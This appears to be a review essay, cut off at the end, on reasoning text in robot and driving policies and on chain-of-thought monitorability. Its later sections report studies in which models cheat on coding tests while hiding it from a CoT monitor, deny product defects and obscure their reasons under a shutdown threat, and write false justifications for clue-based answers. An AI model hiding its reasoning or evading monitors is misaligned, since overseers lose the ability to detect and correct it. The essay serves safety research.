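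The ECoT-Lite researchers tested the value of extra computation more directly by replacing the reasoning text with meaningless filler tokens, which lengthened the policy's sequence but gave it nothing to learn from. Success fell by an average of 3.8 points compared with an ordinary policy. In another variant, the policy read real reasoning text during training but was not taught to write any, and then ran without text. This gained only 2.9 points. The policy benefited most when it both read the text and learned to predict it.

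The filler result is weaker evidence than it looks. Fan and Xiao proved that filler can't replace a written chain, so a policy could gain nothing from filler and still need real steps. But *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* states that it studies tasks that involve common-sense knowledge about objects and scenes rather than logical deduction. A fair test of the circuit argument would need a task like the cup puzzle printed on a card, where hiding the reasoning text from the action expert should hurt performance.

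### Counting button presses

The clearest case of a robot needing text involves counting. In Press Button, a simulated task from the RMBench benchmark, there are two numbers on a table and three buttons. The robot has to press the left button as many times as the left number indicates and the middle button as many times as the right number indicates, then press the right button once to confirm. The robot can't tell from the current image whether it has finished.

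For tasks like this, the policies that Lu and colleagues trained to reason keep a written list of the subtasks so far, and each call adds a new entry to the end. The prompt for each call includes the list under the words "Previous subtask:" and a request for the current subtask. Explicit Reasoning writes the new entry before it computes the movement. TacitVLA computes the movement from the images and the existing list, then writes the new entry while the arm is moving, so the entry can't affect the current movement but is available to every later call.

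On Press Button, No Reasoning, which has no ledger, succeeded in 7.7% of attempts, compared with 73.3% for Explicit Reasoning and 74.3% for TacitVLA. All three policies received the first camera image of the episode and one from 32 movements earlier, so No Reasoning probably failed because it had no record of how often it had pressed the button, rather than because it lacked access to the numbers. On the other three RMBench tasks, which involve ranking blocks, trying out batteries and covering blocks, the three policies scored within about a point of one another. Press Button therefore accounts for almost all of the difference between their four-task means.

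No Reasoning lacks both the ledger and the training on reasoning text here. A policy that learned to write entries but never got to read them back would separate the two effects, but Lu and colleagues don't report one. The ledger is almost certainly what matters, because the training made hardly any difference on the other three tasks and can't teach a policy how many times it has pressed a button in the current episode. But the policy needs the text as a memory between calls, not as a way to think before acting, since TacitVLA's action expert does just as well when it can't read the current entry.

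A policy that depends on its ledger may not keep an accurate record of events. Each entry names the subtask the robot is attempting but not whether the attempt worked, so failed and successful grasps both get entries. TacitVLA finished 99.7% of Press Button episodes with a correct list of presses. About a quarter of its episodes still failed, and in every failure the list was correct but the number of physical presses was wrong. Someone reading only the ledger would have concluded that those episodes had succeeded.

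How much a policy needs the ledger also depends on what other memory it has. On the counting tasks in RoboMME, another simulated memory benchmark, Lu and colleagues gave all three policies access to up to 32 earlier camera frames. No Reasoning succeeded 79.0% of the time without any text, and the ledger policies were only 8 to 11 points better. When the researchers trained on all 16 RoboMME tasks at once, the ledger's advantage on the counting tasks shrank to 2–4 points.

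In 2026 results from RoboMME's creators, which Lu and colleagues quote for comparison, text at run time helped more. Adding a second vision-language model that generates written subgoals raised π0.5's success across the 16 tasks from 17.9% to 29.0%, or to 32.7% when the subgoals included image coordinates. The second model has 4 billion parameters, so some of the gain may come from the additional network. But the subgoals reach the robot as text, so in that design removing the text would also remove the second model's help.

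### Keeping the count without words

Press Button requires the robot to remember how many times it has pressed the button, but the memory doesn't have to be readable. *MemoryWAM* (2026) describes a policy with no written ledger that succeeds on the same task 87% of the time. The policy keeps the first two camera frames and the four most recent ones in full. It also keeps a learned summary of every frame, made up of eight vectors called gist tokens, compared with 120 for a full frame. When the researchers removed the gist tokens, success dropped to 5%, slightly below No Reasoning's 7.7%. LingBot-VA, a policy that keeps every past frame in full, reached 84%. Outside simulation, a two-armed robot running MemoryWAM completed a similar button-counting task in 15 of 20 trials.

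MemoryWAM's higher score shows that a robot can do this task without a written count. It doesn't show that hidden vectors are a better memory than words, because MemoryWAM has about 6 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the RMBench version of TacitVLA, and the two models differ in many other ways.

Other policies with hidden memories have usually failed at Press Button. *M²-WAM* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compresses older images and movements into tables of numbers whose size stays fixed however long the episode lasts. Its policy always succeeded at swapping blocks, another RMBench task that depends on memory, but succeeded at Press Button only 18% of the time. Two other policies with hidden memories, HiMem-WAM and DRAM, scored 8% and 20% in the same comparison.

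Zhang and colleagues suspect that their network reads characters poorly, in which case it may be misreading the numbers on the table rather than losing count. That can't be ruled out, but *MemoryWAM* builds on much of the same design and gets 87%. It also reports that two types of fixed-size memory did worse on this task than its own, which grows by eight vectors with every frame. Compressing a whole episode into a fixed size may lose the small differences that a count depends on. Storing everything doesn't guarantee success, though, since a version of M²-WAM that kept its full history failed Press Button every time.

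A written ledger grows too, but only by a few words per subtask, and it has given more consistent results. Explicit Reasoning, TacitVLA and an earlier policy called WLA-0, which also keeps a ledger, all scored between 73% and 74%. A short written ledger is currently a dependable choice for robots that have to count, and people can read it. If a robot already has a good visual memory for other reasons, the ledger might add little, as it did on the RoboMME tasks, and the developer might leave it out.

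## Whether reasoning text, when a policy reads it, controls what the robot does

A written count of button presses gives a robot information that its current camera image doesn't, but most robot reasoning text only describes a scene the policy can already see. A policy could therefore read the text and still base its movements on the images alone. Someone who finds "pick up the plate" in a robot's log needs to know whether the arm would have moved differently if the words had been different.

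### Changing the text and nothing else

Zawalski and colleagues describe a robot that reached for a hammer when asked for a screwdriver, after it had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver in its reasoning text. The wrong label may have caused the wrong reach, or the backbone may have confused the two tools while processing the image, which could have led to each error separately. Zawalski and colleagues concede that their policy could write one plan and carry out another, although they found that its text and movements often correlated strongly.

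An experimenter can test whether the reasoning text controls the robot's actions by editing the text after the policy has written it, while keeping the images, the instruction and the network the same. For example, suppose the text wrongly labels a hammer as the tool to pick up, and the experimenter changes the label to point to the right tool. If the arm still reaches for the hammer, the label did not control the reach.

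A change in movement after an edit is harder to interpret than no change, because a network may react to any unusual input. A careful experiment therefore compares several edits. A paraphrase should leave the movement mostly unchanged. Deleting the text or replacing it with filler measures how much the policy depends on having any text. An edit that changes the meaning should affect the movement more than a paraphrase does, and should shift it towards what the new text describes.

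### Mechanistic and behavioural faithfulness

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish two standards of faithfulness. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that information from the images affect the robot's movement only through the text the policy writes. Behavioural faithfulness only requires the text to be consistent with itself, the images and the movement, which an observer can assess without intervening.

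Their definitions apply to driving policies that write in three stages: a description of the scene, a justification and a decision such as "lane keeping". A policy is mechanistically faithful if, for any stage $k$ and any replacement text $r'$,

$$P(a \mid do(r_k = r'), o, r_{<k}) = \sum_{r_K} P(r_K \mid r') \, P(a \mid r_K)$$

Here $a$ is the car's trajectory, $o$ is the observation, $r_{<k}$ is the text before stage $k$, and $r_K$ is the last stage, the decision. The left side is the probability of a trajectory after someone overwrites stage $k$ with $r'$, which is written $do(r_k = r')$. On the right side, the policy writes the remaining stages from $r'$ and then drives according to the last one, and the formula averages over the texts it might write. The observation appears only on the left, so the images can't have any further influence once the text is fixed. If an experimenter overwrites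 "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car has to turn right, even when the images suggest staying in the lane.

Few practical policies could meet this standard in full. A car that steered only by the words "turn right" could not locate the kerb. π0.5 and Alpamayo-R1 both give their action experts direct access to the images, and could hardly work otherwise. For real robots, it is more useful to ask how much of the movement the text controls, and which aspects of it.

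Foutter and colleagues consider interventions impractical as a training objective, so they fall back on consistency. They check five pairs: the observation and the description, the description and the justification, the justification and the decision, the decision and the trajectory, and finally the justification and the trajectory. The overall score is a product:

$$\mathcal{F}(\tau) = \prod_{(u,v) \in \mathcal{C}} R(u,v)$$

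$\mathcal{C}$ is the set of pairs, and $R(u,v)$ is 1 if $v$ is consistent with $u$ and 0 otherwise. A single inconsistency therefore reduces the score to 0.

Foutter and colleagues argue that a mechanistically faithful policy always scores 1, because if the policy derives each stage from the one before, each stage should fit the one before. This argument seems to assume that words keep their ordinary meanings. A policy that had learned to steer left whenever it wrote "turn right" would be completely controlled by its text but would fail the check. This is probably a minor problem for policies that learned their words from human-style captions.

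Consistency is necessary for mechanistic faithfulness but not sufficient. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane. The policy writes that there is a tree, that the next lane is clear and that it should change lanes, and then it changes lanes. All five pairs are consistent. But the action expert may have computed the lane change from the images while the backbone generated a separate explanation, and the two may agree only because both are right. Editing the tree out of the images wouldn't show whether the explanation controls the movement, since each could respond to the change independently. The critic that Foutter and colleagues train to score driving explanations has the same limitation, because it also checks consistency.

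### Correcting the text and cutting it short

Zawalski and colleagues ran an early version of the intervention in 2024. They chose the tasks on which their ECoT policy performed worst, such as putting a mushroom in a tall cup or picking up an object it had never seen. The policy succeeded at these tasks 32% of the time. A person could then interrupt the robot once per attempt with a remark like "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the policy's reasoning text to fit the remark, and the policy acted on the corrected text for the next five steps. With these corrections, the success rate rose to 80%.

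The person gave the policy information it lacked, which might help any robot. To check this, the researchers had ChatGPT work the same kind of hint into the instructions for OpenVLA and for RT-2-X, a much larger policy. Neither benefited as much as the ECoT policy. This suggests that the ECoT policy had learned to act on its reasoning text, although the policies also differ in other ways. The experiment didn't test whether wrong text would make the robot do worse.

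Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, introduced a numerical measure called action faithfulness. Their method speeds up an ECoT policy by reusing text from earlier steps, and they wanted to know whether the faster policy still depended on its reasoning. They stop the policy after the first $i$ of its $N$ reasoning steps, force it to output an action $A_i$ at once, and compare this with the action $A$ that it outputs after the full text:

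$$AF_i = \lVert A_i - A \rVert_1$$

The vertical bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences across the components of the action. If the action barely changes when the policy has to skip its last few steps, those steps had little influence, while a large difference suggests that they mattered.

In simulation, the faster version scored about the same as ordinary ECoT for most reasoning steps. A variant that updates the text in the background while the robot keeps moving generally scored lower. Duan and colleagues suspect this is because its text lags further behind the images.

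The score was also notably low when the policy had to act before writing any reasoning, so by this measure, removing all the text changed the action relatively little. Duan and colleagues attribute this to the policy's starting weights, which came from OpenVLA, a policy that acts without text. A policy that falls back on this earlier training when it has no text might still depend heavily on text when it has some. Conversely, a high score for text that stops halfway might only mean that the policy was never trained to act on partial text, since its training didn't include reasoning dropout. The measure can show that missing text disturbs the action, but not that the action follows what the text means.

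### Correct reasoning under a wrong instruction

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly with DeepThinkVLA, whose movements can depend on both the instruction and the reasoning text. The tests used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks at the same table with the same objects. The tasks include turning on the stove, opening a drawer and putting the bowl on a plate, and the starting images don't show which one the user wants.

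Their edit replaces each object's name with another from a fixed list and leaves the other words unchanged. For example, "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They applied the edit to the instruction or to the reasoning text and ran 600 episodes in each of four conditions. In every condition, success meant completing the original task.

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
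|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The policy's own, with object names swapped | 76.5% |
| Object names swapped | The policy's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names swapped | Restored from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

In the last and most informative condition, the researchers ran the policy twice at every call. In the first run, the policy received the correct instruction and the current images, and the researchers kept its reasoning text but discarded its actions. In the second run, it received the wrong instruction and that text, and the simulated robot carried out the resulting actions. The correct instruction could therefore affect the robot's actions only through the reasoning text.

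Restoring the correct text raised success from 11.5% to 59.3% and improved results on all ten tasks. If this policy had ignored its text, success would have stayed near 11.5%. The meaning of the text must have mattered too, because nothing else in the policy's input named the original goal.

Before running the last condition, Trinh and colleagues registered the hypothesis that the policy identifies its target from the reasoning text and not from the instruction. They predicted that success with the restored text would fall only 5 to 15 percentage points short of the clean runs. It fell 38.0 points short, which refuted the hypothesis under the rules they had set in advance. Restoring the text recovered a little over half of the success lost to the wrong instruction.

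Part of the remaining gap probably comes from the instruction, which this policy can still read when it computes its movements. Two texts that disagree may also confuse the policy in a way that neither would alone. The method of inserting the text could also have contributed. When the researchers put the policy's own unaltered text back through the two-run procedure at a single moment, the first action changed by as much as a quarter of its largest component of linear motion. They didn't measure how this affects success over whole episodes.

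The effect also varied widely between tasks. When the policy was given the wrong instruction, restoring the text raised its success rate at turning on the stove from 3.3% to 90.0%. For putting the wine bottle on the rack, the rate rose only from 0% to 10.0%, although the policy succeeded 91.7% of the time with nothing altered.

Swapping the objects in the reasoning text while leaving the instruction correct lowered the success rate by 20.8 points. To see what the robot did instead, Trinh and colleagues looked at five recorded episodes of the stove task. In three of them, the altered text referred to a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was on the table, and the robot turned on the stove anyway. In the other two, the text referred to cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for it. The text in one of these ended with "Turn the knob on the cream cheese." Perhaps this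 policy acts on its text when the text makes some sense in the scene and otherwise relies on the instruction, but five episodes of one task are too few to tell.

Other policies may weight the reasoning text and the instruction differently. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier test of the policy GraspVLA, in which the reasoning text described one task and the instruction another. GraspVLA completed the task in the reasoning text in 94.2% of trials and the task in the instruction in none.

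### When the scene already fixes the task

In an earlier round of runs, the same edit to DeepThinkVLA's reasoning text lowered its score by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but by only 6.2, 4.7 and 3.2 points on the three other LIBERO suites, where the scene does more to determine the task. In one of these suites, every task is to put a bowl on a plate, and the robot needs language only to choose between two identical bowls. In another, each scene has only one task, so a policy that recognises the scene hardly needs language. Trinh and colleagues didn't test these differences for statistical significance, but they are what one would expect if the text matters mainly when the images don't determine the goal.

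Robots will face some situations with many possible tasks and others with only one. In a kitchen after dinner, a robot could do dozens of jobs, and its reasoning text might have a good deal of control over which one it does. At a packing station that handles a single product, a policy might carry on as usual whatever object its text mentioned.

*When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) tests edits to finer details of the text that the same policy writes. Some edits reversed a single claim, such as changing "is now holding" to "is now not holding", or "grasp" to "release". Removing the text altogether changed the gripper command in 18.6% of action chunks, and replacing it with gibberish changed the command in 22.2%. Swapping the action word changed it in 18.8%, hardly more than removing the text did. The policy was sensitive to its text, but the edits didn't move the robot in the direction of the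 new words, and they made no significant difference to success.

This is hard to reconcile with the large effect in LIBERO-Goal, unless the text controls some things and the images control others. A camera image usually shows whether the gripper is holding something, so the policy can disregard a sentence that says otherwise, but an image can't show what the user wants. The text may therefore determine which task DeepThinkVLA pursues, while the images determine how it does so. This explanation is incomplete, because some of the edits in *When Reasoning Helps Action* also changed the identity of objects. Differences between the tasks in the two experiments could explain some of the disagreement. If the explanation is broadly right, an overseer could learn more from the text about the robot's target than about what its gripper will do in the next half second.

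### Depending on text without following it

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) compares edits that change the meaning of the reasoning text with deletion, filler and paraphrase across several driving policies. For AutoVLA and ORION, the presence of some text mattered more than its meaning. The researchers couldn't distinguish the effect of rewriting ORION's text to direct the car the opposite way from the effect of paraphrasing it. Alpamayo-R1's trajectories changed most when the text contained an error of this kind and second most when the text was deleted, so they depend at least partly on what the text means.

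A policy can therefore take its reasoning text as input, drive differently when the text is missing, and still not do what the text describes. The score that Duan and colleagues use would probably not reveal this, because it only measures what happens when the text is missing. An overseer who knew only that ORION needs its text might wrongly trust the text to predict where the car will go.

Language models don't follow their written reasoning completely either. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another, in 396 mismatched pairs, and made the model choose an action immediately. On average, the model assigned a 60% to 67% probability to the action that matched the transplanted reasoning, and 13% to 17% to the action that matched the prompt. The text had less influence as the model came to prefer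 one action more strongly. These figures aren't comparable with success rates in LIBERO, but both show a similar pattern, in which written reasoning has the most control when nothing else has already determined the action.

### How a policy can depend on text that it didn't need

DeepThinkVLA depended so much on its reasoning text that swapping a few nouns could make it fail. Lu and colleagues found that TacitVLA, whose action expert can't read the current text, performs about as well as a policy that reads it. These results don't conflict, because one policy can depend on the text it reads even if another performs well without reading it.

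Lu and colleagues changed the network before training to test whether it could learn the tasks without reading the text. Trinh and colleagues took a network that had already learned to read its text and changed the words. These experiments address different questions, because training can make one network depend on the text even if another could learn to do the same tasks equally well without it.

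The same is true of the two policies in Lu and colleagues' experiment. For TacitVLA, overwriting the current text $r_t$ with any other text $r_t'$ leaves the movement unchanged by construction:

$$\pi(a_t \mid do(r_t = r_t'), c_t) = \pi(a_t \mid c_t)$$

Explicit Reasoning offers no such guarantee, because training has adjusted its action expert to use whatever the text contains. It did better than TacitVLA when the camera was moved and worse when the sensors were disturbed, which may mean that the text affected its movements, helping in the first case and hurting in the second.

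On memory tasks, the equation applies only to the entry TacitVLA is currently writing. Earlier entries are part of the context $c_t$, so changing the recorded number of button presses should change what the robot does next.

Access to reasoning text isn't enough to make a policy follow it. AutoVLA and ORION both take reasoning text as input but largely ignore its meaning. Training also seems to matter. Yin and colleagues tested DeepThinkVLA in a simulator with altered joint limits. With imitation training alone, its success rate fell by 32.0 points, compared with 31.6 for a policy that writes no reasoning. They conclude that text learned purely by imitation doesn't help the robot adapt. The similar drops don't prove that the text had no effect on the robot's movements, but they suggest that a policy can have access to its text for a whole training stage without learning to make much use of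 it. After reinforcement learning, the drop was 24.4 points, or 27.7 when they hid the text. That 3.3-point difference is a modest sign that the policy depended on the text.

### What the designer decides

The designer of a robot policy chooses which parts of the network can read the reasoning text and what else those parts can read. DeepThinkVLA's action decoder reads the instruction, the images and the text, so the instruction can influence the action even when the text conflicts with it. In π0.5, the movement term does not include the instruction. If someone ran Trinh and colleagues' experiment on π0.5, with a wrong instruction but the correct subtask restored, the robot's movements would depend on exactly the same inputs as in a clean run, so the 38-point gap should disappear.

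The same arrangement would make π0.5 more vulnerable to wrong text, because its action expert never sees the instruction and would have only the images to correct for the error. DeepThinkVLA still succeeded 76.5% of the time with the wrong objects in its reasoning, probably because it could also read the correct instruction. Giving the text more control makes it a better guide to the robot's behaviour and a more effective way to correct the robot, but also increases the damage from a badly written subtask.

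The faithfulness of a robot's reasoning is therefore largely an architectural choice. Training and the task determine how closely a policy follows text it can read, but a designer can prevent the current text from influencing the policy at all with one setting in the attention mask. Trinh and colleagues observe that developers currently make this choice implicitly when they pick an architecture.

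Someone who only reads the text may be unable to tell which choice the designer made. On tasks that don't require memory, TacitVLA normally generates no text, but Lu and colleagues suggest that it could generate some while the robot is moving, to make systems such as self-driving cars easier to interpret. Even if that text were sensible, accurate and consistent with everything the car did, it would not influence the current movement, so correcting it would not steer the car.

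## How training changes what the reasoning text reveals

The attention mask determines whether a policy can attend to its own reasoning text, but what the text contains depends on training. Language model researchers mostly advise against grading the text during training, because a model can learn to make it look good. Robotics researchers often grade it anyway. Whether this is a mistake depends on how grading makes the text less informative.

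### Rewarding only the answer

Suppose a language model receives a prompt $x$, writes a chain of thought $z$ and then gives an output $o$, and the developer rewards only the output. In its basic form, reinforcement learning then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ along the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ R(o)\, \big( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o \mid x, z) \big) \Big]$$

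$R(o)$ is the reward, and $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of each piece of text. The first term in the inner brackets makes a chain of thought more likely if it led to a well-rewarded output, and the second does the same for the output itself. The wording of the chain of thought has no effect on the reward. A chain of thought that openly plans to cheat gets the same reinforcement as one that plans the same thing in innocent terms, as long as both lead to the same output, so this kind of training doesn't discourage candour.

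The reward doesn't discourage gibberish either, because a fragment or private abbreviation that works as well as a sentence earns the same reward. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) lists drift from legible English as one of four threats to monitoring. *Open weight training practices and implications for CoT* notes that GPT-5 has already produced illegible passages in its reasoning.

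Experiments on outcome rewards have produced mixed results. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make a chain of thought more monitorable without anyone aiming for this. It links the improvement to narrower, more predictable reasoning and greater attention to the prompt. Training on very hard tasks brought almost no gain, and allowing longer text during training could reduce the gain even when performance rose. Higher monitorability also often coincided with less attention from the answer to the reasoning. The text may therefore become easier for a monitor to use even if the answer depends on it no more than before.

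Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched planted clues. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers instead of disclosing that they had used the clues. This may be because a model is more likely to give an answer after arguing for it than after admitting to a shortcut. If so, the first term of the gradient reinforces the argument.

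Rewarding safe-looking outputs can have a similar effect. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* examined the common precaution of letting the monitor that supplies the reward see only the output. The chain of thought could still become less revealing, for two reasons. A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may start to write safe-looking reasoning too. And because safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking output more likely, rewarding the output reinforces both. Two countermeasures gave a better combination of monitorability and task performance than ordinary training.

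### Penalising what the text says

The best-known experiment on grading the reasoning itself comes from Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, in March 2025. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks where it could earn the reward by cheating, and had a second model read its chain of thought for signs of this. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, roughly

$$R(o) - \lambda M(z)$$

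where $M(z)$ is high when the monitor finds cheating in the text and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A model can avoid this penalty by no longer cheating or by no longer writing about it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, summarise the result: training against a monitor can teach a model to keep the bad behaviour and make it less legible.

Anwar and colleagues trained a small model with 7 billion parameters to write short programs that passed visible tests, and also rewarded it for getting past a CoT monitor. They then picked a checkpoint that cheated often and hid it well, so their results show how far concealment can go but not how often it happens. The model cheated in 86.3% of its solutions, meaning that they passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones. The monitor caught 1.4% of these, a slightly lower rate than the 2.9% of other solutions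 it wrongly flagged.

Weaker training pressure on the chain of thought may reduce monitorability much less. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case where OpenAI accidentally graded chains of thought. OpenAI presented evidence that the grading hadn't damaged monitorability, and the reviewer mostly agreed with its analysis. Tests can miss small losses, though, and these could add up over several generations of models.

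A model can even learn to hide its reasons without being rewarded for it. In an experiment that Anwar and colleagues reproduced, Haskins and colleagues (2026) used synthetic documents to teach a model to conceal product defects from customers. They then trained it on documents describing a CoT monitor and a threat of shutdown if the monitor detected reasoning about concealment. None of the documents contained an example of disguised reasoning, but the model still denied defects and wrote less clearly about why it did so.

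### How well models can control their reasoning

A model needs some control over what goes into its chain of thought to hide a reason. OpenAI calls this ability CoT controllability and measured it in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (March 2026). The test gives a model a benchmark problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid certain keywords, use only lowercase letters or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

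OpenAI tested 13 reasoning models on over 13,000 tasks with instructions about how to write their reasoning. Frontier models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. They followed similar instructions about their final output between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. The models usually interpreted the instruction correctly and often detected that they were breaking it. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it several times, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already" and then used it four more times.

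Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control over their reasoning text than smaller ones, and all of them had less when they reasoned for longer. In one small model that learned mathematics purely by reinforcement learning, controllability fell more than tenfold during training. Telling models about the monitor raised their scores slightly. OpenAI took the low scores as a good sign, but said it didn't know why they were low or whether they would stay that way.

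Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives later figures from OpenAI for chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens. Compliance rose from 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking to 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026.

In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) looked for the causes by tracking two proxies for monitorability: controllability, and how well a model performs when it can't write a chain of thought. The second proxy bears directly on whether the chain of thought is necessary.

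Performance without a chain of thought improved when the base model, before any reinforcement learning, was better at predicting text. Some architectural changes also improved it. Controllability could rise with reinforcement learning and with training on data generated by other models. Wang and colleagues conclude that scaling will make models harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

The finding on reinforcement learning seems to contradict the one from March, probably because the two kinds of training differ. The small model was trained only on mathematics, where the form of the reasoning is irrelevant. Commercial models are also trained on tasks that involve following detailed instructions, and that skill might carry over to the chain of thought. This is a guess, but it is worth testing because developers would learn which kinds of reinforcement learning to worry about.

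Controllability is also an indirect measure of a model's ability to evade a monitor. Writing in lowercase on request is very different from concealing a plan while carrying it out. Inc. Russia reports that, in the November study, models with more control over their text weren't always more successful at evading a monitor.

### Training text to be more informative

Anwar and colleagues argue that developers can also train monitorability directly, without telling the model what a monitor is looking for. They reward a chain of thought for carrying information about the output. They aim to increase the conditional mutual information $I(O; Z \mid X)$, which measures how much reading the chain of thought ($Z$) reduces uncertainty about the output ($O$) for someone who already knows the prompt ($X$).

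To estimate it, they sample $n$ attempts at the same prompt, each with a chain of thought $z_i$ and an output $o_i$. The reward for attempt $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\log \frac{\pi(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{\bar{\pi}(o_i \mid x)}$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the length of the output, and $\bar{\pi}(o_i \mid x)$ is its average probability across all $n$ chains of thought in the group. The reward is high when an output is much more likely after its own chain of thought than after a typical one from the same group. Suppose the model cheats in one of four attempts at a programming task. A chain of thought that lays out the cheat makes the cheating code far more likely than the other three do, so it earns a high reward. A line like "I will now write the function" fits all four programs, so it earns nothing. The reward doesn't depend on whether the output is good or bad, so a chain of thought that hides a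 bad output doesn't earn more.

Two additions make the method safer. The first caps the reward for attempts that are already among the most informative, so that training concentrates on the rest. The second penalizes the model for changing which outputs tend to follow a given chain of thought. Without this penalty, a model could get the reward by inventing a private code in which, say, "carefully" meant that it was about to cheat. The penalty discourages new meanings but can't rule them out.

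The method cut the cheating programmer's rate of cheating from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheats, up from 1.4%. False alarms rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. For the model that had read about monitoring, denials of a defect fell from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of them, up from 39.5%. These are large improvements, but the monitor still missed most of the cheating, and the second model had denied a defect only 0.7% of the time before it was trained to do so.

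Anwar and colleagues also trained a model to shorten its reasoning, as a developer might to save money, and then tried to restore its monitorability. On a set of hard science questions, the method restored 56.3% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80.2% of the savings. On competition mathematics it restored only 23.6%, well short of the "most or all" claimed in the abstract.

The drop in cheating and denial complicates the result. Anwar and colleagues distinguish revelation, in which the model behaves as before but writes about it openly, from replacement, in which it reasons and behaves differently. In the programming experiment, most of the improvement in correct solutions came from replacement. That is welcome, but it means the method changed the model's behaviour more than it exposed it.

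The method also improved models without deliberately induced flaws. On three safety benchmarks, monitors became better at predicting from partial reasoning whether a response would be unsafe. On HarmBench, for example, one monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 60.5% to 70.2%. Chains of thought sometimes became about twice as long. Most of the models were small or had a deliberately induced flaw. Nobody has yet shown that the gains survive further training or occur in stronger agents that learned concealment on their own.

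*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested three other training methods, one of which rewards a model according to a monitor's judgments. Scores generally improved, but by different amounts for different models and monitors, and the paper's two measures of monitorability sometimes disagreed on individual tasks. Anwar and colleagues avoid monitor-based rewards partly because they train the model to satisfy a particular monitor.

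### Robot text begins as a template

A language model's chain of thought may go unscored during training, but a robot policy usually learns its reasoning text by imitating annotations, so the text is scored on how well it matches them. What the text reveals therefore depends first on the annotation template, the list of fields that annotators or annotating models must fill in. If the template for ECoT has no field for people nearby, the policy is unlikely to learn to mention them.

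In *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, Ganai, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue that templates can hurt performance because a fixed list makes the policy write about things irrelevant to its next movement, which can distract it. Companies spend months on annotation guidelines, but nobody has a reliable way to check which thoughts help a robot move. Ganai and colleagues describe the problem as circular because good policies need good reasoning text, but identifying good text requires a good policy.

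Their alternative lets the policy select its own training text. Other models first fill in every field for each demonstration, and the method randomly drops some fields to create many versions. A network then trains in two roles on these versions. In the first, it sees the context $C$ (the image and the task), writes reasoning $Z$ and predicts the action $A$, as a robot would. In the second, it sees the context and the correct action, and writes reasoning that could explain it in hindsight. For each demonstration, the hindsight role proposes several texts, and each gets a weight

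$$w(Z) = \frac{p(Z, A \mid C)}{q(Z \mid C, A)}$$

The numerator of each text's weight is the probability that the first role would write the text and then choose the demonstrated action. The denominator corrects for how readily the hindsight role proposes that text. The method picks one text at random, favouring those with high weights, and trains a new policy on the selected texts. Fields that help predict the action are kept more often, and distracting ones become rare.

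Compared with policies that write every field, the new policies improved manipulation success by 28% and navigation scores by 101%, and reduced a measure of collisions in driving by 21%. On LIBERO-90, their text was half as long. When the task was to put ketchup in a drawer, a policy trained on full lists also named the plate and the bowl. Across LIBERO-90, such a policy listed only objects that mattered to the task 0.03% of the time, compared with more than 25% for the selected text.

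The method keeps only reasoning text that helps to predict what the demonstrator did, so it can drop text that an overseer might want. On LIBERO-90, it favoured short descriptions of the movement, the gripper position and the subtask, and mostly dropped the fields that explained why the robot chose a subtask or movement. In driving, it kept goals and constraints, so the loss of reasons isn't universal. But if a child stands near the counter in a few demonstrations and the demonstrator's arm moves as usual, a sentence about the child doesn't help to predict the movement and will tend to disappear, even though a monitor could have used it.

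### Better driving with the same explanations

After imitation training, developers often use reinforcement learning to improve the robot's movements. Foutter and colleagues examined how this affects the reasoning text in NVIDIA's Alpamayo family of driving models. They compared an imitation-trained version with one also trained with reinforcement learning, using 200 samples from a public validation set. An annotator saw the camera image and both explanations, and judged whether the explanations differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's trajectory was closer, on average, to the human driver's.

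Reinforcement learning reduced sideways error most reliably when the annotator judged that the explanation had also improved. But it often reduced error when the explanation barely changed, including when both versions misdescribed the scene, and sometimes when the annotator preferred the imitation-trained version's explanation. The imitation-trained version did better only when the two explanations differed and neither matched the scene.

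Foutter and colleagues call the link between better explanations and better driving weak and inconclusive. Some categories contain only a few of the 200 samples, so the exact pattern may not hold up. The text can still influence the driving, since edits to the text of Alpamayo-R1 change its trajectory. But the result suggests that reinforcement learning can also improve the driving without relying on the text, leaving a wrong explanation in place that a developer who tracked only the driving score wouldn't notice.

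### Rewarding consistency with Pinocchio

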